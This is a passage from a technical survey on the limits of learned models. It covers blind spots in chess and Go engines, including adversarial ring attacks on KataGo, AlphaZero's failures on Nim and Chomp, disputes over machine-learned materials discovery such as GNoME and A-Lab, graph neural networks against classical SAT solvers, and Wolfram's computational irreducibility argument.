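The transformer rated 2895 has about one parameter for every 4 × 10^35 legal positions. That ratio exaggerates the compression, because most legal positions would never arise in a sensible game. A fairer comparison is with the 15.3 billion training scores, which outnumber the parameters by 57 to one. Memorisation can't explain the transformer's strength, since about 85 per cent of the positions in the test games were not in the training data.

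This much compression is possible because a player needs only to tell good moves from bad ones, and small errors in the scores often leave the choice unchanged. For the same reason, a program can be strong without playing perfectly. A rating measures results against opponents who also make mistakes, in the positions their games reach. Zhou and Riis call a program a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every position that can arise.

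Leela is not an expert in this sense. In a game against Stockfish 12, it missed a forced checkmate in five moves. Its network ranked another move higher, and searching more than a million positions did not correct the choice. Alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

Stockfish has the opposite weakness. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated the game as easily won. Their network rated it a probable draw without any search, and the game ended in a draw. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how common either kind of error is.

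### Rings of stones in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program purely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat this attacker, but it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

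In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker makes a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo still predicts a win many moves after the game is irreversibly lost. Search gives limited protection because it scores the positions where it stops with the same mistaken network, so it reveals the error only if it reaches the capture. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

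KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program defended well against the original attacker but not against new ones. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and in 27 per cent when it searched 65,536. A later attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

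The team also trained its own copy of KataGo in nine rounds, each against the latest attacker. The final copy usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the next attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with changes in size and layout that a human would find trivial.

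One suspected cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which evaluates a position by combining information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to the level of top human players. An attacker adapted to the transformer still won 78 per cent of games against it at the same search setting.

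They now suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. But a lack of such positions in training can't be the whole explanation, since the nine-round copy had trained on many rings and still failed on new variants. No later published result appears to fix the weakness, though the KataGo versions in these tests are now more than two years old.

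### Nim, where one counter changes everything

KataGo makes its worst errors in positions that rarely occur in normal play. In Nim, a children's game, the same kind of training can fail on ordinary positions. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters. Players can find the winning move by writing these numbers in binary.

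| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of the column | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row, the nim-sum, has a 1 wherever a column contains an odd number of ones. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when the nim-sum is zero. Any move from such a position changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd, while every other position has a move that makes all the columns even. Here the player must flip the eights, twos and ones digits of a single heap. Only the heap of nine gets smaller when those digits are flipped, from 1001 to 0010, so the winning move is to take seven counters from it and leave two.

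Each column is a parity problem, which gives a learner no partial credit. The position 1, 3, 5, 5, 2 is lost for the player to move, but adding or removing a single counter anywhere makes it won. If every heap holds a random number of counters from zero to seven and one heap is hidden, the chance that the position is lost is one in eight, whatever the visible heaps contain. In chess, by contrast, you can usually still tell who is ahead when a few squares are covered.

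Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With seven, its network chose moves hardly better than at random and predicted the winner correctly only about half the time. With five, it predicted the winner correctly 90 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions are lost for the player to move, so always predicting a win for that player would be just as accurate.

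When the policy strongly favours a losing move, search can almost entirely overlook the winning one. In the position in the table, the network gave a probability of 97 per cent to taking eight counters, which loses. Only one of the first 65,536 simulations tried the winning move, and only about nine of more than four million did. In a six-heap position where the network gave the losing move a lower probability, search eventually found the winning move.

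Two control experiments suggest that the main problem is the network's difficulty with parity. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored every position separately, move accuracy on five heaps roughly doubled. In the second experiment, they let each player take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. The network was small, so a larger one might manage a few more heaps.

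Versions of this problem occur in chess endgames where whoever must move loses. In one position built to imitate Nim, Leela's network gave a losing move a probability of 50 per cent and the winning move 21 per cent. Search corrected the mistake after examining a few positions, because the Nim game was tiny.

### Two successive positions, and Chomp

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that a restricted class of shallow networks can't compute parity on boards of every size, and so can't play Nim perfectly from the current position alone. One remedy Riis proposes is to show the network the previous position as well.

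Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent removes the heap of three. In binary, that move flips the twos and ones digits of one heap. To restore the nim-sum to zero, the player has to flip the same two digits in another heap and make it smaller, which works only for the heap of two, from 10 to 01. The network can find this reply from the digits that changed, without computing the nim-sum of all the heaps.

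The method needs a previous position with a nim-sum of zero, so it helps a player keep a win but not find the first winning move. *NIM*, from Queen Mary University of London, reports that in supervised training, where the correct answers are supplied, networks given one position tend to stay near chance, while networks given two can learn the rule for restoring a zero nim-sum. Riis stresses that his proofs show what a network can represent and do not guarantee that training will find it.

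In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tried a similar remedy on Chomp. Chomp, like Nim, is an impartial game, in which both players always have the same moves available. In Chomp, a player picks a square on a rectangular board and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses.

A square board has a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, AlphaZero chose the right move on every turn that began in a winning position. It did much worse on slightly oblong boards, where this strategy is unavailable.

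| Game | Best moves, AlphaZero | Best moves, with solver's help | Games without error, AlphaZero | Games without error, with solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 61% | 95% | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47% | 100% | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Showing the network three successive positions didn't help. The share of best moves fell to 48 per cent on the 9 × 10 board and was 46 per cent on the 10 × 11 board. Kong and colleagues explain that a Nim move changes one heap, while a Chomp move removes a whole block and leaves no simple imbalance to correct.

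In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four of their own. AlphaZero played it well but usually made its first error within the first few moves. Wrong training targets may partly explain this. AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions from the results of games, but in 14 per cent of the positions that an exact solver rated as lost, the player to move won because the opponent also erred. AlphaZero would have learned to rate those positions as wins.

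The columns headed "with solver's help" give the results after the team added the exact solver's best moves to the training. The improvement on Chomp suggests that the network could represent much better play than it had learned through self-play. But this method requires solving the game first, and the network's learning was still incomplete. On the 10 × 11 board, the network that played 60 perfect games from the starting position found a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions.

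## Materials discovery: local energy models and the gap to synthesis

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. Chemists look for new crystals to use in batteries, magnets and computer chips. They usually start with a candidate's energy, because atoms tend to settle into arrangements with low energy. Machine-learning models now estimate these energies quickly, much as evaluation functions score chess positions. Researchers dispute whether this has led to many new materials.

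### Too many crystals, too many electrons

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of synthesized inorganic crystals, has 245,944 entries. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (Negishi and Walsh, 2026) cites an estimate that four-element compounds alone allow more than 10^12 compositions. About 10^10 of these pass basic chemical checks, and each could take many different structures.

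Calculating the exact energy of even one crystal is usually infeasible. The quantum state of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates, so for ten electrons, a table with ten values for each coordinate would need 10^30 entries. In 2009, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that finding the lowest energy of a standard model of interacting electrons in an arbitrary magnetic field is at least as hard as every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP.

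Physicists get around this with density functional theory (DFT), which describes electrons by their density, a function of only three coordinates however many electrons there are. A formula that gives the exact energy from the density exists in principle, but nobody has it in a usable form, so DFT programs use approximations. Most of the data in this section come from one called PBE. Calculation time typically grows as the cube of the number of atoms, so a crystal pattern with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long.

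### Adding up neighbourhoods

A network can exploit the fact that an atom's contribution to a material's energy depends mostly on the atoms near it. In a ring of 20 atoms, each of element A or B, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to choose the elements. If each atom's energy depends only on its own element and those of its two neighbours, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases, and eight numbers are enough to calculate the energy of every ring.

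Real atoms can sit at any distance and angle, so a network has to learn a smooth function instead of eight numbers. MatRIS (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. It links atoms within a fixed distance of each other, and links pairs of bonds that share an atom so that it can account for angles. It passes information between neighbours for several rounds, then gives each atom an energy and adds these up. The force on an atom follows from how the total changes when the atom moves.

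This is a convenient form of compositional sparsity, because the same small function applies to every atom. It also makes DFT results unusually informative training examples. A calculation on 20 atoms supplies one total energy and 60 force components, three for each atom. Training takes a lot of compute (335 GPU-days for one leading model), but the trained network can score a crystal with a tiny fraction of the compute DFT needs.

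### When a low energy is low enough

Whether a crystal is stable depends on how its energy compares with that of other arrangements of the same atoms. Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy 400 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below that of the separate elements. A new candidate, A₃B, has an energy 150 meV per atom below the elements. Its four atoms would have a lower energy as one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, which average 200 meV per atom below the elements.

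A₃B is therefore 50 meV per atom above the convex hull. On a graph of energy against composition, the hull is the line that joins the lowest-energy combinations, which here runs from A to AB to B. If A₃B had an energy of −250 meV, it would lie 50 meV below this line and become part of a new hull. Materials scientists call a crystal stable if it is on the hull.

A model can therefore predict energies well by everyday standards and still misjudge stability. The hull is also only a rough guide to what chemists can make. Diamond, for example, is slightly above the hull because it is less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, cite a finding that about half of the materials in the ICSD are on the hull and 90 per cent of the others are within 67 meV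 per atom of it.

### How GNoME searched

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), which used a neural network to choose crystals for DFT calculations. In its main branch, the program generated candidates by replacing some of the elements in known crystals. The network predicted each candidate's energy, and the program discarded those that looked unstable. The team ran DFT calculations on the rest, added the results to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the process.

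Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that were stable according to DFT rose from less than 6 per cent to more than 80 per cent. This cut the number of DFT calculations needed for each stable crystal from about 17 to little more than one, which made GNoME a shortcut for finding crystals with low DFT energies.

DeepMind announced 2.2 million structures below the hull of previously known materials. Many competed with one another, and about 380,000 remained on the hull after the team added all the new structures. The company described these as an "order-of-magnitude expansion" in the stable materials known to humanity. That claim depends on whether the energies are right, whether the crystals are new and whether anyone can make them.

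### Is the energy right?

The best-known test of energy models is Matbench Discovery, in which models predict which of about 256,000 crystals are stable. Its F1 score combines the share of a model's "stable" predictions that are correct with the share of stable crystals that it finds. Zhou and colleagues report an F1 of 0.847 for the largest version of MatRIS. If the two kinds of error are equally common, about 15 per cent of the crystals it predicts to be stable are not, and it misses about 15 per cent of the stable ones. The rules for this result limited training to one public dataset, and models trained on more data can score higher.

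This benchmark treats DFT results as the correct answers, but DFT databases also disagree with one another, as Hart and Pursley (2026) point out in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys*. They tested 14 models on about 1.45 million structures, mostly alloys, from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the models had trained on. The average error was 18 meV per atom for the best model and 127 for CHGNet, an older model. Most models trained on OMat24, a newer set of 118 million structures, had errors between 25 and 36.

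By the same kind of average, independent DFT databases differ by 16 to 30 meV per atom on alloys. After an adjustment for differences in how databases set their zero of energy, the best model agreed with AFLOW about as closely as a second DFT database did. Most of its lead over the other models arose because it had barely moved the atoms from the positions AFLOW supplied. When Hart and Pursley compared the models on identical positions, the lead shrank from 7 meV to 0.4 meV. Several models still came close to the best agreement that the DFT data allow, so for ordered alloys the shortcut works about as well as this test can measure.

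A model trained on PBE energies also learns PBE's errors. The databases in the alloy test all use PBE, so they can agree with each other and still share those errors. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (Song, Pang and Cheng, 2026) made a wider comparison of 55 databases and found that the worst-matching tenth of formation energies differed by more than 205 meV per atom. A crystal can therefore count as stable or unstable depending on which database supplied its energy.

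Unfamiliar chemistry is harder for these models. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on organic molecules in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. After training on chains of two to six carbon atoms, many models predicted forces well in chains of seven to thirteen. A longer chain contains more atoms but few new neighbourhoods, so a sum of local terms should stay accurate. But all the models failed on carboxylic acids after training mainly on alcohols and aldehydes. An acid combines their functional groups on a single carbon atom, creating a neighbourhood absent from the training data.

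Locality explains another failure less well. Models trained on molecules with an acid group at one end did badly on molecules with an acid group at both ends, even though each group's surroundings were familiar. Either the two ends influence each other, or the networks had not learned to separate one group's contribution from the rest of the molecule. On most of the tasks, errors on unfamiliar molecules were often about ten times as large as on familiar ones. Models pretrained on millions of molecules did no better overall than models trained from scratch.

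### Is the crystal new?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's predictions. They picked ten crystals at random from its public list of 384,870 stable structures and traced every one to a known structure. They concluded that there was "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 41,000 entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which makes most of them impractical.

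Their main objection concerns disorder. GNoME lists TbSmSeO₂ as a compound in which terbium and samarium occupy separate positions. The two elements have the same charge here and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions. The crystal would then have the same structure as La₂SeO₂, a known compound.

The DFT calculations missed this because they describe matter at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, atoms tend to minimise E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, which grows with the number of possible arrangements. Mixing two elements equally adds k ln 2 of entropy for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which lowers E − TS by about 76 meV per shared position at 1,000 °C. Two of every five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are on such positions, so the reduction is about 30 meV per atom. To be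 more stable, an ordered crystal would need an energy lower than the mixed crystal's by more than that amount, which is unlikely when the two elements are so similar.

The problem appears to be widespread. Artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which cover about 34 per cent of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1 per cent of structures. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind responded to the critique by saying it stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper.

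*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals with ICSD entries from after 1980. About 77 per cent of the sample reused a known formula pattern (NaCl and KBr, for example, share the pattern AB). None had the same formula as a known crystal, and only 3.6 per cent used a known combination of elements. Most of the sample therefore puts new combinations of elements into known formula patterns. DeepMind did not fully describe how it chose the 5,000, so the full list may differ.

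Nguyen and colleagues also grouped crystals by structural similarity. Only 36 per cent of the GNoME sample fell into groups that existed by 2010, compared with 61 per cent of the real crystals that chemists reported later. This fits poorly with Cheetham and Seshadri's ten matches out of ten, perhaps because a chemist who treats similar elements as interchangeable finds more matches than an automatic measure gives. The share was also 36 per cent for hypothetical crystals from the Materials Project, a large DFT database, so the gap between computed and real crystals is not specific to machine learning.

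Some critics want the GNoME paper retracted, as *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (Chawla, 2025) reported in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2025. Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in the GNoME data, along with 43 triplets and one quadruplet. That makes about 1,300 surplus entries, or a third of one per cent of the stable list. The group also estimated that more than 10 per cent of the stable structures may be near duplicates of existing crystals, which would be a much larger problem. *Duplicate dilemma*, by Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, answered the article in February 2026, but it discussed databases of experimental crystals. Neither DeepMind nor *Nature*, which published the paper, appears to have replied publicly to the calls for retraction.

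Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generates whole crystals, and users can request particular properties. To demonstrate it, its developers made one of its proposals, the hard oxide TaCr₂O₆, and found that the tantalum and chromium atoms in their sample were disordered. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) identifies the sample as a known compound with equal amounts of the two metals. Chemists first described the compound in 1971, and it was in the collection the developers had used to check whether proposals were new.

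Nobody had previously reported the exact ratio in TaCr₂O₆, in which a third of the metal atoms are tantalum. But Juelsholt's reanalysis of the X-ray data puts tantalum's share in the sample at 43 per cent, closer to the 50 per cent in the known compound. He could not match MatterGen's other public predictions to known compounds, except for some iron-based oxides that its developers had already flagged as probably disordered in reality. This case alone therefore doesn't show how often MatterGen rediscovers known compounds.

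In a broader test, Negishi and Walsh took crystals from five generative models and kept those that were chemically plausible and close enough to the hull. Between 81 and 92 per cent of these either copied a training crystal or could be reached from one by swapping elements and letting the atoms settle.

| Crystals | Copy of a training crystal | Reachable by swapping elements | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
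| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% |
| Database crystals held back from training | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% |

The last row is a useful baseline. A high share of substitutions means that a much simpler program could have found most of the generator's crystals. It doesn't make the generator worse than a chemist, because chemists have long found new compounds by swapping elements in old ones. Song and colleagues cite a comparison in which swapping ions in known compounds produced stable crystals more reliably than four generative methods did. In their own search for stiff materials, which gave each approach the same number of DFT checks, generated crystals met the target more often, but screening crystals already in databases found the stiffest material.

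### Can anyone make it?

Researchers have disputed evidence from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, that predicted crystals are easy to make. A-Lab mixes and heats powders, then identifies the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and human help raised the total to 43. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had mistaken for the ordered ones A-Lab was trying to make.

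In 2026, A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published an *Author Correction* in *Nature* acknowledging concerns about both the identification of the products and their novelty. According to Briefly's summary, *Author correction*, a manual re-analysis upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The developers also explain in the correction that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The two sides still disagree about what the robot made. Even on the developers' account, A-Lab is weak evidence that chemists can make compounds unlike any they already know.

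Two compounds about equally close to the hull can differ greatly in how easy they are to make. Schlesinger and colleagues compare LaGaO₃ and LaNb₃O₉, which are 33 and 31 meV per atom above it. When chemists heat the ingredients for LaNb₃O₉, a competing compound, LaNbO₄, has a much stronger tendency to form. LaGaO₃ has no competitor that strong. The team scored recipes by how strongly they favour the target over its competitors, where lower is better. The published recipe for LaGaO₃ scored 40 meV per atom, and the one for LaNb₃O₉ scored 102. About 92 per cent of 2,495 successful recipes scored below 100.

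They then applied these limits to 2,673 hypothetical oxides from Chemeleon, another generative model. About 60 per cent were more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. Of the rest, about 60 per cent had no recipe that scored below 100, so roughly one in six passed both tests. The energies came from CHGNet, the least accurate model in Hart and Pursley's alloy test, so many individual results could be wrong, although CHGNet is probably more accurate for oxides than for alloys. Four machine-learning models built to predict whether a material can be made generally overestimated the chances of making the same oxides. Such models have many examples of successful syntheses to learn from but very few reliable examples of failures.

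Local energy models calculate energies quickly, which might help with predicting the effects of disorder and temperature. The training data largely leave these out because DFT databases consist mostly of small, perfectly ordered structures at absolute zero. Two elements can share 16 positions equally in 12,870 ways, which is too many for routine DFT, but a local energy model could calculate the energy of each arrangement and estimate whether the atoms stay ordered at a given temperature. Predicting synthesis also requires information about which compounds form first, how atoms move through the solid, and which recipes failed, but chemists seldom publish their failures.

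## Random constraint problems, cellular automata and ciphers: where fitted models find little

Energy models for crystals work because the same local rules apply to every atom. In some other problems, a network has much less to learn. A random-number generator can produce logic puzzles with unrelated constraints, and very simple programs can produce patterns that nobody knows how to predict without running the programs. Cryptographers design ciphers so that the output has no usable regularity.

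### Why random puzzles are hardest near a threshold

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every constraint, or clause, in a logical formula holds. Each clause lists conditions, at least one of which must be met, as in "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₇ is true". The problem is NP-hard even with only three conditions per clause (3-SAT). To make a random 3-SAT instance, a program picks three variables at random for each clause and sets each condition to "true" or "false" with equal probability.

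The difficulty depends mainly on α, the number of clauses per variable. A random assignment satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with N variables has 2^N × (7/8)^(αN) solutions on average. This average drops below one when α passes 5.19, but large formulas almost always have a solution when α is just below about 4.27 and almost never have one when it is just above. Between the two values, a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average above one.

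Well below the threshold, solutions are so plentiful that a search can make many poor choices and still find one. Well above it, contradictions tend to appear after a solver has set relatively few variables, so it can rule out whole groups of assignments early. Near the threshold, a solver often has to set a large share of the variables before it detects an early mistake.

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews a more detailed explanation that physicists developed from the theory of disordered magnets. At about 3.9 clauses per variable, the solutions of a 3-SAT formula split into exponentially many clusters. You can move within a cluster by changing a few variables at a time, but reaching another cluster means changing a sizeable fraction of all the variables. Clusters of near-solutions, which violate a few clauses, are even more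 numerous, and a search that accepts only improvements usually gets stuck in one.

The same theory led to survey propagation, an algorithm that estimates how often each variable is true or false across the clusters. It fixes the most one-sided variables, simplifies the formula and repeats. It solved formulas with 100,000 variables at ratios up to about 4.2. In large random formulas, the clauses around a typical variable rarely form short loops, and survey propagation relies on this. Random instances therefore have some structure, but it comes from how they are generated and is much the same in all of them.

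Longer clauses leave a wider gap between the solutions that exist and those that fast algorithms can find. With K conditions per clause, solutions exist up to about 2^K ln 2 clauses per variable, but for large K the best known algorithms stop finding them at around 2^K (ln K)/K. For K = 10, these formulas give about 710 and 236. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, describes a similar gap in a club of n people where any two are friends with probability one half. The largest group of mutual friends has about 2 log₂ n members. Richard Karp's simple 1976 method finds a group about half that size, and in almost 50 years nobody had found a fast method that reliably did better. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, even assuming P ≠ NP.

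### Graph neural networks against classical solvers

Like survey propagation, a graph neural network treats a formula as a graph of variables and clauses that exchange messages, but it learns from examples what the messages should contain. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) trained two such networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, on random formulas with up to 256 variables.

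They compared the networks with several classical methods. Focused Metropolis search picks a violated clause at random and tests a flip of one of its variables. It always makes the flip if this reduces the number of violated clauses, and sometimes makes it even if the number rises. Simulated annealing tests flips anywhere in the formula and gradually becomes less likely to accept those that increase the number of violated clauses.

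| Method | Solvable 3-SAT formulas solved | Solvable 4-SAT formulas solved | Highest workable ratio, large 3-SAT | Highest workable ratio, large 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.15% | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75% | 82.61% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| QuerySAT | 92.38% | 66.57% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| NeuroSAT | 84.48% | 47.52% | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |

The first two columns of results cover formulas with up to 256 variables. The last two give the estimated ratio of clauses to variables at which each method stops working on very large formulas. Such formulas have solutions up to ratios of 4.27 for 3-SAT and 9.93 for 4-SAT. The networks came fairly close to the classical methods on 3-SAT, which most earlier papers had used, but fell well behind on 4-SAT. They also got worse on formulas larger than those they were trained on, while the classical methods remained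 stable.

The team also tested graph colouring, in which linked nodes must have different colours. With three colours and up to 256 nodes, one network solved 92 per cent of the solvable graphs, simulated annealing solved 90 per cent, and focused search solved nearly all of them. That network has to be trained afresh on every graph, so the training can't be reused on other graphs. On graphs with 1,024 nodes, it took about a minute on a graphics processor, while focused search took six thousandths of a second on an ordinary processor. NeuroSAT and QuerySAT are several years old, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about newer designs.

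Colouring also shows how a network can fail on easy instances. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) tested a network trained to rule out impossible values, and it failed on graphs that a classical backtracking program colours trivially. Swapping any two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so at the start no colour is impossible for any node. This leaves the network nothing to learn about the first step, whereas a backtracking program picks a colour and continues.

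Two members of the benchmark team had already been in a dispute about such networks. In 2022 Martin Schuetz and two colleagues at Amazon reported that a graph neural network matched or outperformed existing solvers. One test was to find the largest independent set in a graph, the largest set of nodes with no links between them. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, tried a greedy algorithm that repeatedly takes the node with the fewest remaining neighbours and deletes those neighbours. On graphs where every node had five neighbours, its sets were 6 per cent larger than the network's. With a million nodes, the greedy algorithm was more than 10,000 times faster. Boettcher (2022), in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, found that a greedy algorithm also won on another of the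 original problems, splitting a graph in two to cut as many links as possible.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, objected that sparse random graphs suit greedy algorithms and don't resemble real networks. They also improved their graph neural network, which then matched the greedy algorithm on graphs with three neighbours per node, at 94.7 per cent of a theoretical upper bound. But Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had already listed standard methods that do better, reaching more than 98 per cent.

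Later tests covered denser graphs and newer networks. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, compared learned methods with KaMIS, a classical solver running on a single processor thread. On random graphs with 3,000 nodes and an average of 100 neighbours per node, the sets KaMIS found averaged 201.5 nodes, compared with 194 for the best learned method. The greedy algorithm averaged 184, and DIFUSCO, a learned method that had also fallen short on the travelling salesman problem, averaged 171. On graphs from real social and scientific networks, almost every method, including the greedy algorithm, did about equally well, probably because these graphs were easy.

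Theoretical limits can also be too pessimistic about graphs of practical size. As the average number of neighbours grows, the largest independent set that any known fast algorithm can find shrinks towards half the size of the largest that exists. Umar, Barbier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms*, ran the greedy algorithm on graphs with 100,000 nodes and up to 1,000 neighbours per node. Its sets were still about 64 per cent of the maximum size estimated by an approximate formula. A learned solver could therefore be useful at these sizes without overcoming the theoretical limit, but it would have to beat classical solvers that already do better than the limit suggests.

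### Backdoors in industrial formulas

Engineers use SAT solvers for many tasks, such as checking whether a chip design can ever reach a faulty state. These solvers must be able to prove that a formula has no solution, as well as find a solution when one exists. Modern ones often settle industrial formulas with millions of variables, but they can fail on random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold that have only a few hundred.

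One measurable difference is the size of a formula's backdoor, a set of variables that makes the rest of the problem easy once they have values. Suppose every three-condition clause in a formula mentions x or y. Setting x and y then either satisfies each of those clauses or leaves it with at most two conditions, and formulas with such short clauses can be solved in linear time. Trying all four settings of x and y therefore solves the formula, even if it has a million other variables. In general, as *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026) explains, a backdoor of k variables that works for every setting replaces one hard formula with 2^k easy ones, or about a million when k = 20.

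Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) coined the term "backdoor" in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* and found backdoors in real-world problems. Some car-configuration and logistics formulas with thousands of variables have backdoors of only a few variables. By contrast, *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) cites a proof that, for certain natural solving methods, the backdoors of random 3-SAT formulas almost always grow in proportion to the number of variables. Trying every setting of the backdoor variables then takes exponential time.

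The survey suggests that industrial formulas have small backdoors because engineers build complex systems from standard patterns. If so, these formulas are easy to solve partly because of how people design systems, and more efficient designs without such patterns might be much harder to check.

Backdoors don't fully explain why solvers succeed. A solver has to find the backdoor or benefit from it without knowing where it is. The backdoor may also have too many settings to try them all in practice. In a 1,500-variable formula from a 2002 competition, the smallest backdoor that a set of search programs found had 47 variables, which allow 1.4 × 10^14 settings. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) proves that, if P ≠ NP, some families of formulas are NP-complete even though their backdoors are easy to find.

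Another candidate is community structure, in which variables form groups that mostly share clauses with one another. Experiments link it to faster solving, but *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves hardness results suggesting that it isn't enough on its own to make solving fast.

### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

A random formula is hard because it has many unrelated clauses, but a system with a one-line rule can also be hard to predict. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that this permanently limits AI in science. He treats every natural process as a computation and holds that most complicated processes are equally sophisticated computations. A predictor is also a computation, so it generally can't reach the answer in fewer steps than the process itself. Wolfram calls this computational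 irreducibility. He adds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", aspects that a shorter calculation can predict, and that science mostly studies these.

Wolfram illustrated this by training networks on several systems. One network, with about 800,000 parameters, was trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide to continue the pattern. Its output was usually right where the pattern was simple and only vaguely right elsewhere. Another network compressed cellular-automaton patterns to two numbers each and reproduced them very roughly. A third predicted the paths of three bodies under gravity, and did well only when the paths were fairly simple. A fourth was trained to fill in the steps that turn one string of letters into another under fixed replacement rules. It sometimes got long stretches right before making errors near the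 end.

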